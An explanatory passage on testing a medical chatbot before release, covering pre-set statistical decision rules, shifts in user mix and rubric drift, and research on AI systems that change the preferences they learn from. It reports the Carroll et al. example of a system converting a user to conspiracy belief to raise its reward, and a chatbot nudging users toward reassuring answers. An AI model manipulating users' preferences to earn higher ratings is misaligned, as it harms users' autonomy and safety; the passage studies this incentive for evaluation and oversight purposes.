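The company now compares a new version of the chatbot with the current one. Each version goes to 5,000 users, who each give one rating. Approval rises from 70 to 73 per cent, an increase of 3 points with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 to 4.8. Clinicians also score 400 answers from each version, with a separate random sample of questions for each. Failures on their rubric rise from 8 to 20, or from 2 to 5 per cent.

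standard error = √(0.02 × 0.98/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.013

95% interval = 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.013 ≈ 0.005 to 0.055

Failures have therefore risen by 3 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 5.5. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The release decision now depends on the rule.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release if approval rises, unless the test shows that failures rose by more than 2 points | The lower end, 0.5, is below 2 | Release |
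| Hold if the test shows any rise in failures | The lower end, 0.5, is above 0 | Hold |
| Release only if the test rules out a rise in failures of 2 points or more | The upper end, 5.5, is above 2 | Hold |
| Subtract the rise in failures from the rise in approval | 3 - 3 = 0 | Tie |
| Do the same, but count each failure ten times | 3 - 30 = -27 | Hold |

The company has to choose its rule before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can find a defensible rule that gives the answer they want. Suppose it chose the third rule, which requires evidence that the new version isn't much worse. It would then hold back the release, even though users prefer the new version.

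The third rule also gives the company a reason to run a large enough test, because a small one makes release harder. With 400 answers per version, a new version exactly as safe as the old one would pass only about half the time. With about 770 answers per version, it would pass about 80 per cent of the time. Under the second rule, a small test makes release easier, and a chatbot whose true failure rate had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent would still pass about 62 per cent of the time with 400 answers per version.

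Using the same questions for both versions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, on the same 400 questions, both versions fail on 5, the old one alone fails on 3, and the new one alone fails on 15. The totals are still 8 failures for the old version and 20 for the new one, but the interval for the increase narrows to about 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

Before the test starts, the company should name the person who will apply the rule. In the invented case, this is the medical director. She can change the rule for later releases, but not for this one. Any exception, such as releasing a version that fixes a dangerous fault in the current one, must already be in the rule. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch attributes the decision to "we" rather than to a named person.

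The developers then read the 20 failed answers, repair what they can and test again with new questions. The company should limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure, because an unsafe version with a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one of five tests.

The rule should also cover warnings that nobody can yet measure. If a tester says the chatbot feels wrong, the developers could ask for examples, write a test based on them and run it before release. Requiring examples stops a vague dislike from blocking every update, but the tester's concern could still delay this one.

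Published system cards include parts of this procedure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a significance test to compare the forecast rates of policy violations with those of the previous model. The rate for sexual content that broke its rules rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. OpenAI judged that this was still low and that the model met its safety bar, but it gave no number for the bar, so readers can't check whether the company had set it beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use, which the company introduced mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. The card also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The invented company could likewise show clinicians' failures and users' approval on one chart, so that readers see both results together.

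### Changes in the people behind the scores

Approval can rise after release because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users approve of the chatbot and 300 don't. If 150 of the dissatisfied users leave, approval among the rest rises from 70 to 82 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Rising approval is a warning sign when fewer people are giving ratings, especially if people who pressed thumbs down leave more often. The company should then survey those who left and report approval for everyone who started in the same month.

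New users can change the average too. Suppose 80 per cent of younger users and 60 per cent of older users approve. If the share of older users grows from 10 to 40 per cent, overall approval falls from 78 to 72 per cent, although the chatbot and both groups' opinions haven't changed. Developers can recognise this cause by a change in who uses the service or what they ask about. They can recalculate approval with the original mix of users, then repeat both release tests with the new users and questions. OpenAI faced a shift of this kind. It said many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

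Clinicians' standards can still drift after release, or change with new medical guidance, so clinicians should rescore the same 100 old answers every few months. If the chatbot's failure rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, but the old answers now also fail 4 per cent of the time, the standard has probably changed rather than the chatbot. The company should date each version of the rubric and score the old and new chatbots with both versions for at least one release. Otherwise, changes in measurement can make comparison impossible. OpenAI reported that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation method since making them.

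### Systems that change what users want

A harder problem arises if the chatbot changes the preferences it learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of this problem in which a person's scores for the same action depend on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and scores the first one at -100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at 100. Over three steps the total is -100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total will convert Bob, although he didn't want that at the start.

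The invented chatbot could have a milder version of this incentive. A new user might want warnings about serious causes, but after months of soothing answers, find them upsetting and give a thumbs up only to reassuring answers. Her ratings would be sincere, but the chatbot would have helped create the preference behind them, and retraining on her latest ratings would reinforce that preference.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. Each takes a different view of whose judgement should count.

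| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Can reward making users easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
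| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The user's now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick influence and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the user could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

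They consider standard RLHF closest to the final-reward objective, because people judge answers after reading them. A minimum standard set by clinicians, as in constrained training, resembles the privileged objective. It stays the same when users' preferences change, but the clinicians need to justify it.

The analysis also raises a doubt about OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A longer horizon can help a system avoid clickbait, which pleases people at first but later reduces their trust. But it also gives the system more time to influence people and benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a long enough horizon makes influence the best strategy if the changed person gives higher scores on average than the original person ever would. The proof and examples use simplified models, so they show that the incentive can exist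 but don't measure how strongly it affects real chatbots.

They define influence by comparing someone's preferences with how those preferences would have developed without the system. The invented company can estimate this by giving 1,000 randomly chosen applicants the chatbot now and another 1,000 access after three months. Both groups can still use the clinic's ordinary services. At the start, half of each group prefers the reassuring headache answer. Three months later, 62 per cent of users and 52 per cent of the waiting group prefer it. The chatbot has shifted preferences by about 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 14.

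That shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. Users may have learned that most headaches are harmless, and services such as tutoring are meant to influence people in helpful ways. The company should show users their original answers, give them accurate facts about the risk and ask which view they endorse. Meanwhile, the developers should stop training on long-term users' ratings of reassurance and use the waiting group's ratings instead. If users reject the shift once they have the facts, the developers should restore the earlier balance of warnings and reassurance.

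### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A reviewer needs dated documents and separate figures for each group, because a final report with one average score can't show whether the company reconciled the two sets of goals or let one override the other.

| What to ask for | Evidence of reconciliation | Evidence of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the experts' goal | A reason for each change, including changes prompted by users | Standards that fell after the system failed them |
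| Ratings from each group | Separate scores, repeated items and agreement within each group | One pooled set of ratings |
| A sample of disputed answers | A recorded cause for each, with tests of both groups' reasons | A label of "user error" or "expert caution" for every dispute |
| Records of the talks | Decisions that changed, remaining objections and the name of whoever settled them | Consultation after the company had made the decision |
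| The training objective | Weights, scales and floors, with reasons | Weights that depend only on how many ratings each group supplied |
| Release results | Both groups' results with intervals, and a rule dated before the test | One group's results, or a rule written afterwards |
| Monitoring after release | Results for people who left, new users and a comparison group | Approval among current users only |

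The reviewer can also test how much influence each group had. Suppose the developers use the full objective to choose the best of several candidate answers to each of 300 disputed questions, then choose again with the users' scores removed. If only 2 of the 300 choices change, user feedback had almost no effect on the disputes, however many people the company consulted. The reviewer can test the experts' influence the same way, by removing the clinicians' scores or floor.

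The number can be small even if the company treated users fairly. If most of the disputes concerned signs of a stroke, clinicians should usually prevail, and many users may have changed their minds after learning the facts. The reviewer should sort the 300 questions by the cause of the dispute. If the clinicians' preferred answer wins on 95 of 100 medical facts and on 50 of 100 matters of tone, the pattern is consistent with clinicians prevailing where they have expertise. If it also wins on 95 of 100 matters of tone, the company should have to explain why clinicians decided those.
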